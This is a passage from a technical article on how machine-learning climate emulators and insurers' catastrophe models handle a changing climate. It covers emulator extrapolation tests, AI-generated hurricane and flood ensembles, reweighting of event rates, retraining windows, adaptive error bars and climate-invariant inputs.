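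Giving a model carbon dioxide as an input creates a different problem. An earlier version of ACE2 that has this input reproduces the warming of the land, but the warming disappears when researchers hold carbon dioxide constant. In physics-based models, a warming sea alone produces about two-thirds of it (0.60 of 0.90 °C). To see how a model can get the total right and the causes wrong, let $S$ be the warming of the sea, $C$ the rise in carbon dioxide and $T$ the warming of the land:

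$$T = aS + bC .$$

If $C$ has always been about $k$ times $S$, the record determines only the sum $a + bk$. A model that attributes all the warming to carbon dioxide therefore fits the record as well as one with the correct split, but their predictions differ once the inputs stop moving together. If carbon dioxide returned to its starting level while the sea stayed warm, the physics-based models would still show 0.60 °C of land warming, while ACE2 would show almost none.

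### From emissions straight to temperature and rain

Some climate emulators, learned models that imitate a climate model with much less computing, predict monthly temperature and rainfall directly from greenhouse gases and air pollution, without simulating the weather. Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, trained four such emulators to imitate five physics-based climate models. In the baseline test, the emulators learned from 1850–2014 and three emission scenarios, then predicted a fourth, moderate scenario. The team then withheld each of the other scenarios in turn.

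Both networks handled an emission scenario missing from their training data much better when it lay between the other scenarios than when it lay beyond them. Without the lowest-emission scenario in training, errors on it were 45 to 67 per cent above the baseline for a U-Net, a common image-processing network, and 29 to 137 per cent above it for ClimaX, a foundation model (a large network already trained on a broad set of climate simulations). Withholding the highest-emission scenario raised the U-Net's errors by 27 to 69 per cent and ClimaX's by up to 42 per cent. When the missing scenario lay between others, the U-Net's errors fell and ClimaX's rose by at most 16 per cent.

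The failure on the lowest-emission scenario is surprising, because other scenarios pass through the same temperatures on their way to higher ones. The training data probably lacked the mix of gases and pollution that produced those temperatures. Checking each variable separately might not reveal this gap, as with the cyclones missing from FourCastNet's training data. A third network, ConvLSTM, stayed within about 4 per cent of its baseline on every withheld scenario.

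Training the networks only on 1850–2014 and testing them on 2015–2023 mostly reduced their errors compared with the baseline test, which ran to 2100. Nine years just after the training period are an easier test, so the smaller errors don't show that the networks handle new years better than old ones.

*Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (Navarro, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by removing every future scenario from training. It compared errors on randomly withheld data from 1850–2014 with errors on later years. The ranges cover two climate models.

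| Change in error | 2015–2023 | Low emissions, to 2100 | High emissions, to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, temperature | −3% to −1% | −4% to −2% | −4% to −3% |
| ConvLSTM, temperature | −4% to −2% | −4% to −3% | −5% to −3% |
| ClimaX, temperature | +3% to +5% | +4% to +5% | +6% to +8% |
| U-Net, rainfall | +2% | +3% to +4% | +5% to +7% |
| ConvLSTM, rainfall | 0% to +2% | +2% to +4% | +4% to +7% |
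| ClimaX, rainfall | +3% to +5% | +4% to +5% | +7% to +8% |

Rainfall predictions became less accurate for every network, most of all under high emissions. Accuracy on temperature held steady except in ClimaX, which had the lowest errors overall but lost the most accuracy. The team attributes the difference between rainfall and temperature to physics, since temperature follows carbon dioxide fairly directly, while rainfall also depends on thresholds and local moisture.

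These percentages are lower than the earlier study's 137 per cent, but the networks had little accuracy to lose. Their errors were between 0.8 and 1.1 even on the withheld historical data, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for good emulators. In the 2025 study, which had a stronger baseline, errors in temperature and rainfall rose by similar percentages, so it is too early to conclude that emulators can extrapolate temperature safely and fail only on rain.

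### Alternative hurricane seasons at AXA

A physics-based model takes far more computing power than a learned one to simulate thousands of years. Insurers therefore want to use learned models to create weather that could have happened but didn't, and run it through their flood and damage models. The insurer AXA and the flood modelling firm JBA Risk Management both use SFNO, a later relative of FourCastNet that simulates a year in 12.8 minutes on one graphics processor. They vary the results by making small changes to the starting weather and by using several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights.

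NVIDIA's *Spotlight* describes AXA's experiments with software that NVIDIA supplies. AXA simulated Hurricane Milton, which hit Florida in 2024, starting from several dates around its formation. The simulations reproduced its unusual track but made its winds somewhat too weak. Another ensemble contains 1,024 simulations of Hurricane Helene, all starting 39 hours before it became a tropical storm.

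To create whole seasons, AXA runs the model for six weeks at a time, starting every two weeks from the weather of various years. It discards the first week, so that the simulation can move away from the observed weather, and then records every hurricane that forms in the next four weeks. The short runs limit the build-up of model bias and keep the simulation closer to its starting climate, but they also make it less independent of the weather that really occurred.

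The simulated tracks cover the same regions as historical ones and extend beyond them. Meynadier, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Use of NVIDIA FourCastNet model to improve tropical cyclones risk modelling*, also set out to compare how often hurricanes of each category make landfall. This matters more for a loss curve than where the tracks go, but NVIDIA's account gives no figures for it. NVIDIA says the winds need a bias correction and finer spatial detail before AXA can use them to assess risk. If that correction matches the winds to historical storms, the catalogue's intensities will again depend on the assumption that the past resembles the future.

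### A thousand winters on the Elbe

JBA's study is better documented. In *Evaluation of AI-based seasonal weather ensembles as input for fluvial flood risk*, Ashcroft, Poulston and colleagues (2026) started from eight dates in November 2023, with nine versions of the weather on each date, and ran each version through 14 copies of the SFNO network. This gave 8 × 9 × 14 = 1,008 winters, or about 300 years of weather by NVIDIA's count. SFNO does not predict rain, so a second network estimated it from the other variables. A conventional river model then turned rain and temperature into flows at 1,362 points in the Elbe basin. The team combined each winter with the soil and snow conditions of 43 past Decembers, giving 43,344 seasons of river flow.

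The simulated winters were slightly too dry and the average flows slightly too low. For heavy rain, the ensemble came closer to the historical return levels than a standard industry method, which resamples and perturbs past storms and tended to exaggerate the extremes. The simulated storms were also more varied. When the team placed days of extreme rain on a grid based on their two main spatial patterns, the AI storms filled 80.9 per cent of the cells, compared with 50.1 per cent for the industry method and 18.8 per cent for the historical record. The historical figure is low partly because the record has only 44 winters, while the industry method produced 1,000. Ashcroft and colleagues also point out that variety doesn't prove the storms are plausible.

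The test of extremes has two weaknesses. First, the team calculated the historical rain from ERA5 with the same second network instead of using measured rain, so any error in that network affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Second, they fitted Gumbel distributions, which have no upper limit. If SFNO had a ceiling on heavy rain like the LSTM's ceiling on river flow, these fits would not show it. The team chose the Gumbel because the shape parameter is too uncertain in a short record, but 1,008 simulated winters would have been enough to estimate it for the AI ensemble.

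Ashcroft and Poulston, in *AI weather forecasting*, ran the winters through JBA's flood and catastrophe models. They estimate that floods in the real winter of 2023/24 affected 220,951 people in the basin, the second-highest total since 1981. In the worst simulated winter, floods affected about three times as many people, and peak flows at five major cities could be at least 50 per cent higher than the real ones. A single storm in late January caused over 98 per cent of that winter's impact. The fourth-worst winter, more than twice as damaging as the real one, had three smaller floods in quick succession. An insurer whose reinsurance applies separately to each event would recover different amounts in these two winters.

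### What the ensemble inherits from November 2023

The worst of these 1,008 winters is not necessarily a 1,000-year event, because they all grew out of the same November. Suppose a share $s$ of the variance in winter rainfall depends on conditions already present in November, such as ocean temperatures. For $m$ simulated winters from each of $Y$ starting years, the variance of the average, as a fraction of the variance between single winters, is

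$$\frac{s}{Y} + \frac{1-s}{Ym} .$$

Raising $m$ shrinks only the second term. If $s$ is 10 per cent, the average of 1,008 winters simulated from one November has a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the average of 43 real winters from different years. The simulated average has the smaller standard error only if $s$ is below about 2 per cent. JBA partly addressed this problem by using soil and snow conditions from 43 different years, but the weather came from a single year. AXA's use of various starting years is safer in this respect.

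The influence of the November starting conditions may also fade during a run of up to 16 weeks. The starting year would then hardly matter, but the winters would reflect the model's own climate, which it learned from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, a period centred on 1997. JBA's simulated winters were slightly warmer than the historical average. This could mean that some of the warmth of 2023 persisted or that the model has a warm bias, and the published comparison can't distinguish between the two. Ashcroft and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept for present-day risk and do not attempt to model future climate.

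### Catalogues that start from climate simulations

Fathom, a flood modelling firm owned by the reinsurer Swiss Re, avoids some of this by training on simulated climates. Addor, Hoch and colleagues (2026), in *Generating extreme floods using multi-millennial high-resolution simulations*, describe a chain for the United Kingdom with three steps:

- A diffusion model learns from many runs of a physics-based climate model, CESM2, and generates further years of coarse weather.
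- A second diffusion model, trained on reanalysis data, refines the weather to a grid of about 10 km.
- A process-based river model calculates the flows.

The climate runs include various levels of warming, so the catalogue can represent a climate that nobody has observed. Fathom trained its model on about 1,000 simulated years and generated tens of thousands for the expected climate of 2030, according to The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Fathom's *EGU 2026* presents the physics-based final stage as a way to test whether the generated weather is useful for assessing real flood risk. Addor and colleagues say the chain reproduces the frequency and severity of floods in the United Kingdom, but their conference abstract contains no figures.

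Verisk also starts with a physics-based climate model. Verisk's *AI in catastrophe modeling embedded in the science* explains that learned models correct biases in the climate model's output and help add local detail. Verisk combines the two, according to its *A new framework for global climate simulation*, because even the best climate models have substantial biases and running one at high resolution for a whole catalogue would take too much computing power.

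Both approaches replace one stationarity assumption with another. The event rates can follow the simulated climate instead of the past, but Fathom's second diffusion model learned from the recent past how local rain relates to large-scale weather. If warming makes downpours more intense within the same large-scale pattern, that relation changes (concept shift). A bias correction fitted to past observations has the same weakness, because the climate model's errors may differ in a warmer world. Any error in how the climate model responds to warming also carries over into the catalogue.

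### Why more simulated years do not remove a bias

Suppose the true annual probability of a flood is $p$, and a learned model produces it with probability $q$. An analyst who counts such floods in $N$ independent simulated years gets an estimate $\hat{p}$ with a mean squared error of

$$E[(\hat{p}-p)^2] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{N} .$$

More years reduce only the second term. For example, a 200-year flood has a $p$ of 0.5 per cent, but a model might produce it with a probability of 0.35 per cent.

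| Simulated years | Bias (percentage points) | Sampling error | Total typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 50,000 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

With a 1,000-year catalogue, a 95 per cent interval around the model's probability runs from about zero to 0.72 per cent and includes the true value. With 50,000 years, the interval narrows to 0.30 to 0.40 per cent and excludes the true value. The larger catalogue is more accurate, but its narrow interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Baxter and colleagues raise a similar concern about using large learned ensembles to study extremes, because the models do not yet respond reliably to the sea temperatures and other conditions that researchers prescribe.

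The size of the training set also limits accuracy. *Fast emulation of climate models for precipitation and flood impact modelling* (Marshall, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives 50,000 years or more as an example of how much data is needed to estimate flood losses. A training set of 1,000 years contains about five 200-year floods at any one place, so a direct count of them has a standard error of about 45 per cent. A diffusion model can generate 50,000 years with about 250 such floods, which lowers the apparent error to 6 per cent. The model's estimate may be better than the direct count because the model also learns from milder floods and from other places, as a fitted extreme value curve does. But the 6 per cent includes only sampling error, and leaves out any difference between the model's flood frequency and that of the climate.

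## Can reweighting, retraining or wider error bars keep a model current?

Insurers can update an event catalogue by reweighting it if they know how much each event's rate has changed and the catalogue already contains the right kinds of event. For hurricanes, the size of the change is in dispute. Three sets of rate changes for about 2 °C of global warming raised one catalogue's average annual loss by between 10 and 44 per cent. Retraining on recent data removes outdated years but makes the estimate noisier. Some methods automatically widen their error bars when predictions start to miss, but this doesn't work for a 200-year loss because it happens too rarely.

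### Changing event rates is importance weighting

The usual way to adapt a catastrophe model to a new climate is to change how often its events occur and leave their losses alone. Turner (2023), in *Climate Change Physical Risk in Catastrophe Modelling*, describes this as current practice and says that it is relatively easy to do. If event $i$ had the rate $\lambda_i$ in the old climate and has the rate $\lambda_i'$ in the new one, the new average annual loss is

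$$\sum_i \lambda_i' L_i = \sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i L_i , \qquad w_i = \frac{\lambda_i'}{\lambda_i} .$$

Machine-learning researchers use the same formula and call it importance weighting. If $\ell(x)$ is a predictor's error on input $x$, its average error under new conditions is

$$\int \ell(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)\,dx = \int w(x)\,\ell(x)\,p_{\text{old}}(x)\,dx , \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} .$$

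In both cases, the analyst weights each past example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. *Adjusting catastrophe model ensembles using importance sampling* (Jewson, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to hurricane catalogues. Unlike probabilities, which must add up to one, the rates in a catalogue can all rise together if storms become more frequent.

Suppose the two largest events in the earlier four-event catalogue become 20 per cent more frequent.

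| Loss (billion dollars) | Old rate | Weight | New rate | Old return period (years) | New return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.024 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 1.2 | 0.006 | 200.5 | 167.2 |

The average annual loss rises 12.5 per cent, from 0.8 to 0.9 billion dollars, and the return period of a loss of 15 billion or more drops from about 40 years to 34. The largest possible loss is still 40 billion.

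Many commercial catalogues assign their events to simulated years, so modellers apply the weights by copying and deleting events. Pope and Phibbs (2025), in *Insured U.S. Hurricane Loss Under a 2°C Warmer Climate*, did this with a 100,000-year catalogue from the insurer MS Amlin. They grouped the storms by category and by the region of their strongest landfall, and took the change in each group's rate from a model by the firm Reask. For example, a 25 per cent increase in a group with 5,000 landfalls would mean adding 1,250. They drew the extra storms at random from the catalogue and gave each a random year. Going from 1.1 °C to 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures raised the average annual loss by 39 per cent and the 200-year annual total by 26 per cent.

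### Missing events and shrinking samples

The weight is the new rate divided by the old rate, so it is undefined for an event whose old rate is zero. Importance weighting therefore requires the old distribution to give some probability to every event possible under the new one (the support condition). Turner points out that rate changes cannot represent new kinds of event and cannot easily represent larger storms or slower-moving hurricanes.

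Sousounis (2021), then at AIR, defends the method for horizons of 10 to 30 years in *Quantifying physical risk from climate change*. Sousounis argues that the climate changes slowly compared with year-to-year variation, so today's catalogue already contains the events of the near future. The argument is reasonable for a catalogue of simulated storms, which extends well past the historical record, as long as the modeller simulated the right extremes. It is less convincing for a learned model trained only on that record.

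Even when the support condition holds, uneven weights waste data. For independent values with equal variance, a weighted average of $n$ values is only as precise as an unweighted average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

values, the effective sample size. Weights of 1 and 1.2 in equal numbers keep 99 per cent of the sample, so modest changes in hurricane rates cost almost nothing. Large shifts are very expensive. If an input follows a normal distribution that moves up by $\delta$ standard deviations, the effective sample size is roughly $n e^{-\delta^2}$. Out of 10,000 examples, a shift of one standard deviation leaves about 3,700, a shift of two leaves about 180, and a shift of three leaves about one. A handful of the most extreme old cases then determine the whole estimate.

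If a large neural network fits every training example exactly, no error is left to reweight, so weighting may hardly change its predictions. Weighting helps most with a misspecified model, like the earlier straight line fitted to a cubic damage curve.

### Which year's climate does the catalogue represent?

A weight compares two climates, so a modeller has to know which climate the old rates describe. Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007), who worked at RMS, argued that once hurricane activity differs from its long-term average, a risk assessment must state which period it covers. The historical rates it starts from also need a stated period, because a long average lags well behind the present.

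Researchers usually publish projections for a fixed amount of warming, and modellers have to convert them. CLIMADA, an open-source catastrophe model from ETH Zurich, includes a conversion that Stephen Jewson developed in 2021. It assumes that the frequency of storms changes exponentially with global temperature $T$:

$$f(T) \propto e^{\beta T}, \qquad \beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{K}{100}\right),$$

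where $K$ is the projected percentage change for 2 °C of warming. The code averages $e^{\beta T}$ over the catalogue's baseline years and again over the 11 years around the target year. The second average divided by the first is the weight. For Category 4–5 storms in the North Atlantic, the median projection is a rise of 11.3 per cent for 2 °C. With CLIMADA's temperatures for a moderate emissions scenario, the adjustments needed for 2025 are:

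| Baseline | Warming from baseline to 2025 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2024 | 0.93 °C | −20% | +5% | +31% |
| 1980–2021 | 0.53 °C | −12% | +3% | +17% |

An analyst who applied the full 11 per cent to a 1980–2021 catalogue to estimate today's risk would overcorrect almost fourfold. It is also possible to undercorrect. Pope and Phibbs applied their increases to Moody's medium-term rates, which they treated as describing the present climate. If they had applied the same increases to a long-term average, they would have left out the warming that has already happened.

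Turner quotes a projected 13 per cent rise in the proportion of cyclones that become very intense, and suggests raising the rate of such storms by 13 per cent. That is correct only if the total number of cyclones stays the same. If the total fell by 14 per cent, the rate of very intense storms would drop by about 3 per cent.

Jewson (2024), in *Projecting Future Tropical Cyclone Frequencies*, combined the same projections with the uncertainty in historical rates for six ocean basins. In every case, the average frequency in 2025 differs from the 1980–2021 average by less than 5 per cent, a difference smaller than the standard error of that historical average. The North Atlantic had 72 Category 4–5 storms in those 42 years, giving a standard error of 13.5 per cent.

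Liu, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) find a much larger change in *Recalibrating Risk*. They estimate hurricane numbers and strength from ocean and atmospheric conditions in ERA5, and relate these to global temperature since 1980. At 1.2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, they put Category 4 landfalls 20 per cent above the historical average and Category 5 landfalls 22 per cent above. Their baseline runs to 2025, later than Jewson's, so the baseline can't explain the gap. Jewson counts all storms in an ocean, not only landfalls, but the source of the projections probably matters more. Jewson's come from many climate models, in most of which the total number of storms falls. Liu and colleagues extend a recent increase that may be partly due to cleaner air and natural variability, whose contributions need not continue as the world warms.

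### Why more strong hurricanes barely raise the rarest losses

In *The blind spots in climate-adjusted catastrophe modelling*, Rye, who heads modelling research at the WTW Research Network, increased Category 4–5 landfalls in a US hurricane model by 20 per cent. The 2-year loss rose by 15 per cent, but the 200-year loss rose by only 5.5 per cent. This is surprising because Category 4 and 5 hurricanes cause many of the worst losses, so making them more frequent should affect the rarest losses most.

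Rye explains that most simulated years are mild. In a 100,000-year catalogue, 90 per cent of years have losses at or below the 10-year level, so a storm added to a random year has a 90 per cent chance of landing in one of them. The rarest losses change little because the loss curve is usually shallow at that end. If every event that causes at least a given loss becomes 20 per cent more frequent, the new 200-year loss is the old 240-year loss, which is usually only a little higher. In the four-event catalogue, both are 40 billion dollars. At the 2-year level, the curve is steep in percentage terms because many years have almost no loss.

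Percentages can also mislead here, because the larger percentage increase can be the smaller increase in dollars. If the 2-year loss were 2 billion dollars and the 200-year loss 200 billion, Rye's increases would be 0.3 billion and 11 billion.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied several sets of rate changes to one catalogue. The changes came from their own model, STORM (which simulates cyclone tracks in present and future climates), and a 2020 review of projections led by Thomas Knutson.

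| Source of the rate changes | Average annual loss | 2-year loss | 500-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 1.2 °C | +15% | +31% | +3% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2 °C | +44% | +89% | +6% |
| STORM, about 2 °C | +17% | +35% | +3% |
| Knutson review, 2 °C | +10% | +17% | +3% |

They then compared the reweighted catalogue with a full simulation of STORM's future storms. Both had almost the same number of landfalls in each category, but the average annual loss rose by 11.4 per cent in the full simulation, compared with 17 per cent under reweighting. The increase in losses grew with the return period in the full simulation but shrank under reweighting, and above 50 years the full simulation gave higher losses.

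The difference arose because storms changed within each category. The average Category 5 landfall caused $83 billion of damage in the full simulation and $76 billion in the reweighted catalogue. More major hurricanes reached Florida, where more property is exposed, and Category 5 has no upper limit, so storms can grow stronger without leaving it. Reweighting by category works only if losses within each category keep the same distribution. A change in that distribution is concept shift, which category weights cannot correct. The full simulation could be wrong about Florida, but reweighting by category cannot represent such changes at all.

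Finer groups capture some geographic differences. Pope and Phibbs compared regional rate changes with a single national set, and the rise in average annual loss went from 42 to 39 per cent, while the rise in the 200-year total went from 25 to 26 per cent. Rye proposes multiplying the largest losses by an extra factor, as catastrophe models already do to reflect rising repair costs and long evacuations after a disaster. This would raise the maximum loss, but Rye gives no values for the factor.

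### How many past years should a model learn from?

A modeller can also refit the model to recent years alone, which amounts to giving older years a weight of zero. Under the same straight-line trend as before, with slope $b$ and yearly noise $\sigma$, the average of the last $n$ years lags by $(n+1)/2$ years. Its mean squared error for the coming year is

$$\frac{b^2(n+1)^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} .$$

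Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$n^2(n+1) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{b^2}, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad n^3 \approx \frac{2\sigma^2}{b^2} .$$

If the slope is 1 per cent of $\sigma$ a year, $n^3$ is about 20,000, which gives the 27-year window mentioned earlier. At that slope, any window between 20 and 35 years gives a typical error within 4 per cent of the minimum. Doubling the slope shortens the best window to 17 years.

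Rarer events need longer windows. The yearly count of a Poisson event with rate $\lambda$ has variance $\lambda$, and if the rate grows by a fraction $g$ a year, the slope is $g\lambda$, so the formula becomes $n^3 \approx 2/(g^2\lambda)$. With growth of 0.5 per cent a year, the best window is about 35 years for all US hurricane landfalls, 51 years for major ones and 149 years for Category 5 landfalls in Florida. So no single window suits a whole catalogue, and for the rarest storms even the record since 1900 is too short. River floods have the same problem. *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* reports that, across 84 US records of more than a century each, using part of a record improved estimates only for floods up to the 25-year level.

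Instead of cutting off old data entirely, actuaries often use credibility weighting:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{recent average} + (1-Z) \times \text{long-term average}, \qquad Z = \frac{n}{n+k} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of recent years, and $k$ is the variance of yearly counts around the true rate divided by the variance of the true rate between periods. As noted earlier, major hurricanes made landfall in the US at a rate of 0.91 a year from 1995 to 2005 and 0.65 a year over the long term. If the true rate varies between periods with a standard deviation of 0.2, $k$ is about 16, $Z$ is 0.40 and the estimate is about 0.75 a year. The formula assumes that the true rate moves around a fixed average, so under a steady trend it gives the long-term average too much weight.

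*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) derives the best weights for past periods when a learned model's data distribution changes at random. If each period has few examples, pooling all the data is best. If examples are plentiful and each period resembles the last with correlation $\varphi$, the latest period gets a weight of $\varphi$ and all periods share the remaining $1-\varphi$ equally, which is credibility weighting with $Z = \varphi$. The method deals with the random changes that remain after an analyst has accounted for predictable ones, so the analyst still has to model a warming trend.

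Nobody knows the size of the shift in advance. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a method for choosing how much past data to use without knowing it, and bounds the resulting error. Developers also often withhold the newest data for validation, the step in which they compare models, which leaves older data for training. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) recommends training on the newest data and validating on older data instead, with a similar gap in time between them. This works only if the data change about as much going backwards in time as going forwards.

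### Does training for distribution shift beat ordinary training?

Researchers have developed many training methods meant to keep models accurate under distribution shift, for example by making a network rely on features that look the same in every training environment. In 2020 the DomainBed benchmark showed that carefully tuned ordinary training could match or beat many of them. The 2022 benchmark Wild-Time tested shifts over time. On one task, classifying scientific papers, accuracy fell by roughly 20 per cent on later data, and specialised methods did not substantially close the gap.

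Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks using the same setup. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on conditions absent from training. The last column is for networks trained directly on the new conditions, which indicates what accuracy is achievable.

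| Task | Ordinary training | Best of eight specialised methods | Trained on the new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in speech (video, sound and text) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

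Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which seems too harsh for motor faults, the task closest to physical measurement. But no method was consistently best, and picking the best one after seeing the results overstates how well the methods work as a group. The method that did best on the kitchen task came last on motor faults, behind ordinary training. An insurer preparing for a future climate could not know which method to choose.

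Methods that model change over time have more encouraging results. The method in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) came first in nine of ten tests on real data. On Yearbook, a collection of American school portraits since 1905, it made 20.5 to 37.8 per cent fewer errors than the next best method. Fine-tuning with Jeong and colleagues' weights also improved several existing methods on Yearbook. However, hairstyles and clothes change gradually, and a model that follows their trend could fail on a hazard whose trend stops or reverses, just as extrapolating flood trends often failed on US rivers.

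How quickly a model loses accuracy also depends on the type of network. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) tested networks on portraits, product reviews and scientific papers. The networks that were most accurate on data from their own period generally lost accuracy fastest. They relied on fine details that soon went out of date. Large pretrained networks with fixed internal layers started out less accurate but declined more slowly. Choosing a model by its score on data from the training period can therefore favour one that loses accuracy quickly. None of these benchmarks measures performance on rare extremes, which matter most to an insurer.

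### Error bars that adjust themselves

If a modeller can't correct a prediction, widening its error bars at least acknowledges the problem. Jewson multiplies an uncertain historical rate $x$ by an uncertain climate factor $k$. If the two are independent, the variance of the result is

$$V(kx) = E[k]^2\,V(x) + V(k)\,E[x]^2 + V(k)\,V(x) .$$

Uncertainty in the storm rate has three terms: one from the short record, one from the projections, and a third that is negligible. For Category 4–5 storms in the North Atlantic, the short record remains the larger source of uncertainty until the 2030s. In 10 of the 12 combinations of basin and storm strength, adding climate change increases the standard error for 2025 by more than 10 per cent, although the average rate hardly changes.

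A wider range around a rate has little effect on a one-year loss curve. Suppose the rates in the original four-event catalogue are either all half as high as stated or all one and a half times as high, with equal probability. The average annual loss stays the same, and the return period of a loss of 15 billion dollars or more rises only from 40.5 to 40.6 years. Over a decade, the chance of at least two such losses rises from 2.7 to 3.1 per cent. Because the one-year curve barely changes, an insurer that wants protection against uncertain rates has to add a margin deliberately.

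Conformal prediction is a way to derive error bars from a predictor's past mistakes. The analyst measures the errors on withheld cases and chooses a width that covers, say, 90 per cent of them. If new cases come from the same distribution, the error bars will cover about 90 per cent of those too. Distribution shift breaks this guarantee. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version that changes the width after every outcome:

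$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t) .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of misses the analyst will accept and $\alpha_t$ is the setting used at step $t$, with a lower value giving wider error bars. The term $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. However the data change, the actual share of misses over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

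$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T} .$$

For a daily river forecast with a target miss rate of 10 per cent and $\gamma$ at 0.05, the average miss rate over ten years differs from the target by at most about half a percentage point. But the guarantee covers only this average rate, so the forecast could miss on about 36 days a year, including the day of the highest flood every year.

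For a 200-year annual loss, $\alpha$ is 0.005 and there is only one outcome a year. With the same $\gamma$, the limit on the difference takes more than 4,000 years to shrink to 0.005, the size of the target. Each year without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.00025, so after 20 quiet years the method has lowered its estimate to the 100-year loss. A single miss then pushes $\alpha_t$ below zero, which makes the error bars infinitely wide for about 160 years. Reducing $\gamma$ to 0.001 avoids these swings, but one miss then moves the estimate only from the 200-year loss to the 250-year loss.

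Even if the true risk had doubled, there would be an 82 per cent chance of no such loss in 20 years, and so no sign that anything was wrong. Pooling data from many sites would provide feedback sooner, since a hundred independent sites would together exceed their 200-year levels about once every two years. But real sites are not independent, because one large storm can hit many at once.

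## Can physics or simulated data supply what the record lacks?

Physics and simulation can create storms that a catalogue lacks, which reweighting cannot do. In 2025, researchers estimated the severity of a 50,000-year heatwave from only 400 runs of a climate model. But such estimates describe the simulated climate, and physical models give different directions of change for hurricanes. In one of them, changing the measure of humidity turns a 15 per cent rise in Atlantic landfalls into a 48 per cent fall.

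### Inputs that keep their meaning in a warmer climate

Many climate models divide the atmosphere into columns about 100 km wide, too coarse to simulate individual clouds. Researchers can train a neural network on a more detailed simulation to predict how clouds heat and moisten each column. These networks often fail in a much warmer climate. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) fixed much of the problem by changing the networks' inputs.

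Humidity is the clearest example. Specific humidity, $q$, is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Its maximum, $q_{\text{sat}}$, rises by about 7 per cent per degree, or 72 per cent over 8 °C. Air that is 80 per cent saturated might hold 10 grams in a cold climate and 17 grams in a warm one, which could be more than the network ever met in training. Relative humidity,

$$\text{RH} = \frac{q}{q_{\text{sat}}(T)},$$

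is 80 per cent in both cases. Using it turns extrapolation into interpolation, as long as clouds respond to a given relative humidity in the same way in both climates.

Beucler and colleagues also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air, and adjusted the heat flux from evaporation. They trained their models on a simulated ocean-covered planet 4 °C colder than the present, then tested them on other simulations. The last row of the table shows networks trained on the test conditions.

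| Mean squared error | Cold ocean planet | Ocean planet 8 °C warmer | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network trained on the test conditions | 172 | 362 | 116 |

With the original inputs, the network did worse than linear regression in the warm climate, and longer training made it worse. The relative humidity transformation alone cut the error in the warmest tropics to between a tenth and a fifth of its original size. With all three transformations, the network came within 17 per cent of one trained in the warm climate. The transformations worked less well on a planet with continents, partly because evaporation works differently over land.

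Finding good transformations also took simulated data. Beucler and colleagues compared candidates in a climate 4 °C warmer than the training climate, then confirmed their choice at 8 °C. Transforming the inputs is still useful when networks can train on simulations of several climates. With data from both the cold and the warm planet, networks with transformed inputs did better in about 95 per cent of comparisons.

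### Letting a network find the stable inputs

Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, automate the choice of inputs. CERA uses inputs from the present climate and from one 4 °C warmer, but outcomes only from the present. Each input is a column of air, described by its temperature and water content at 30 heights. Three parts of the system train together:

1. An encoder converts the data at each height into three numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original data from them. Both learn from columns in both climates.
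2. A penalty pushes two of the three numbers towards the same distribution in both climates. The third is exempt, so it can carry information that has to differ between them.
3. A predictor learns to calculate the effects of clouds and rain from the two matched numbers, using outcomes from the present climate.

The quantity that training minimises is

$$(1-\lambda_p-\lambda_E)\,L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_p\,L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda_E\,\text{EMD} ,$$

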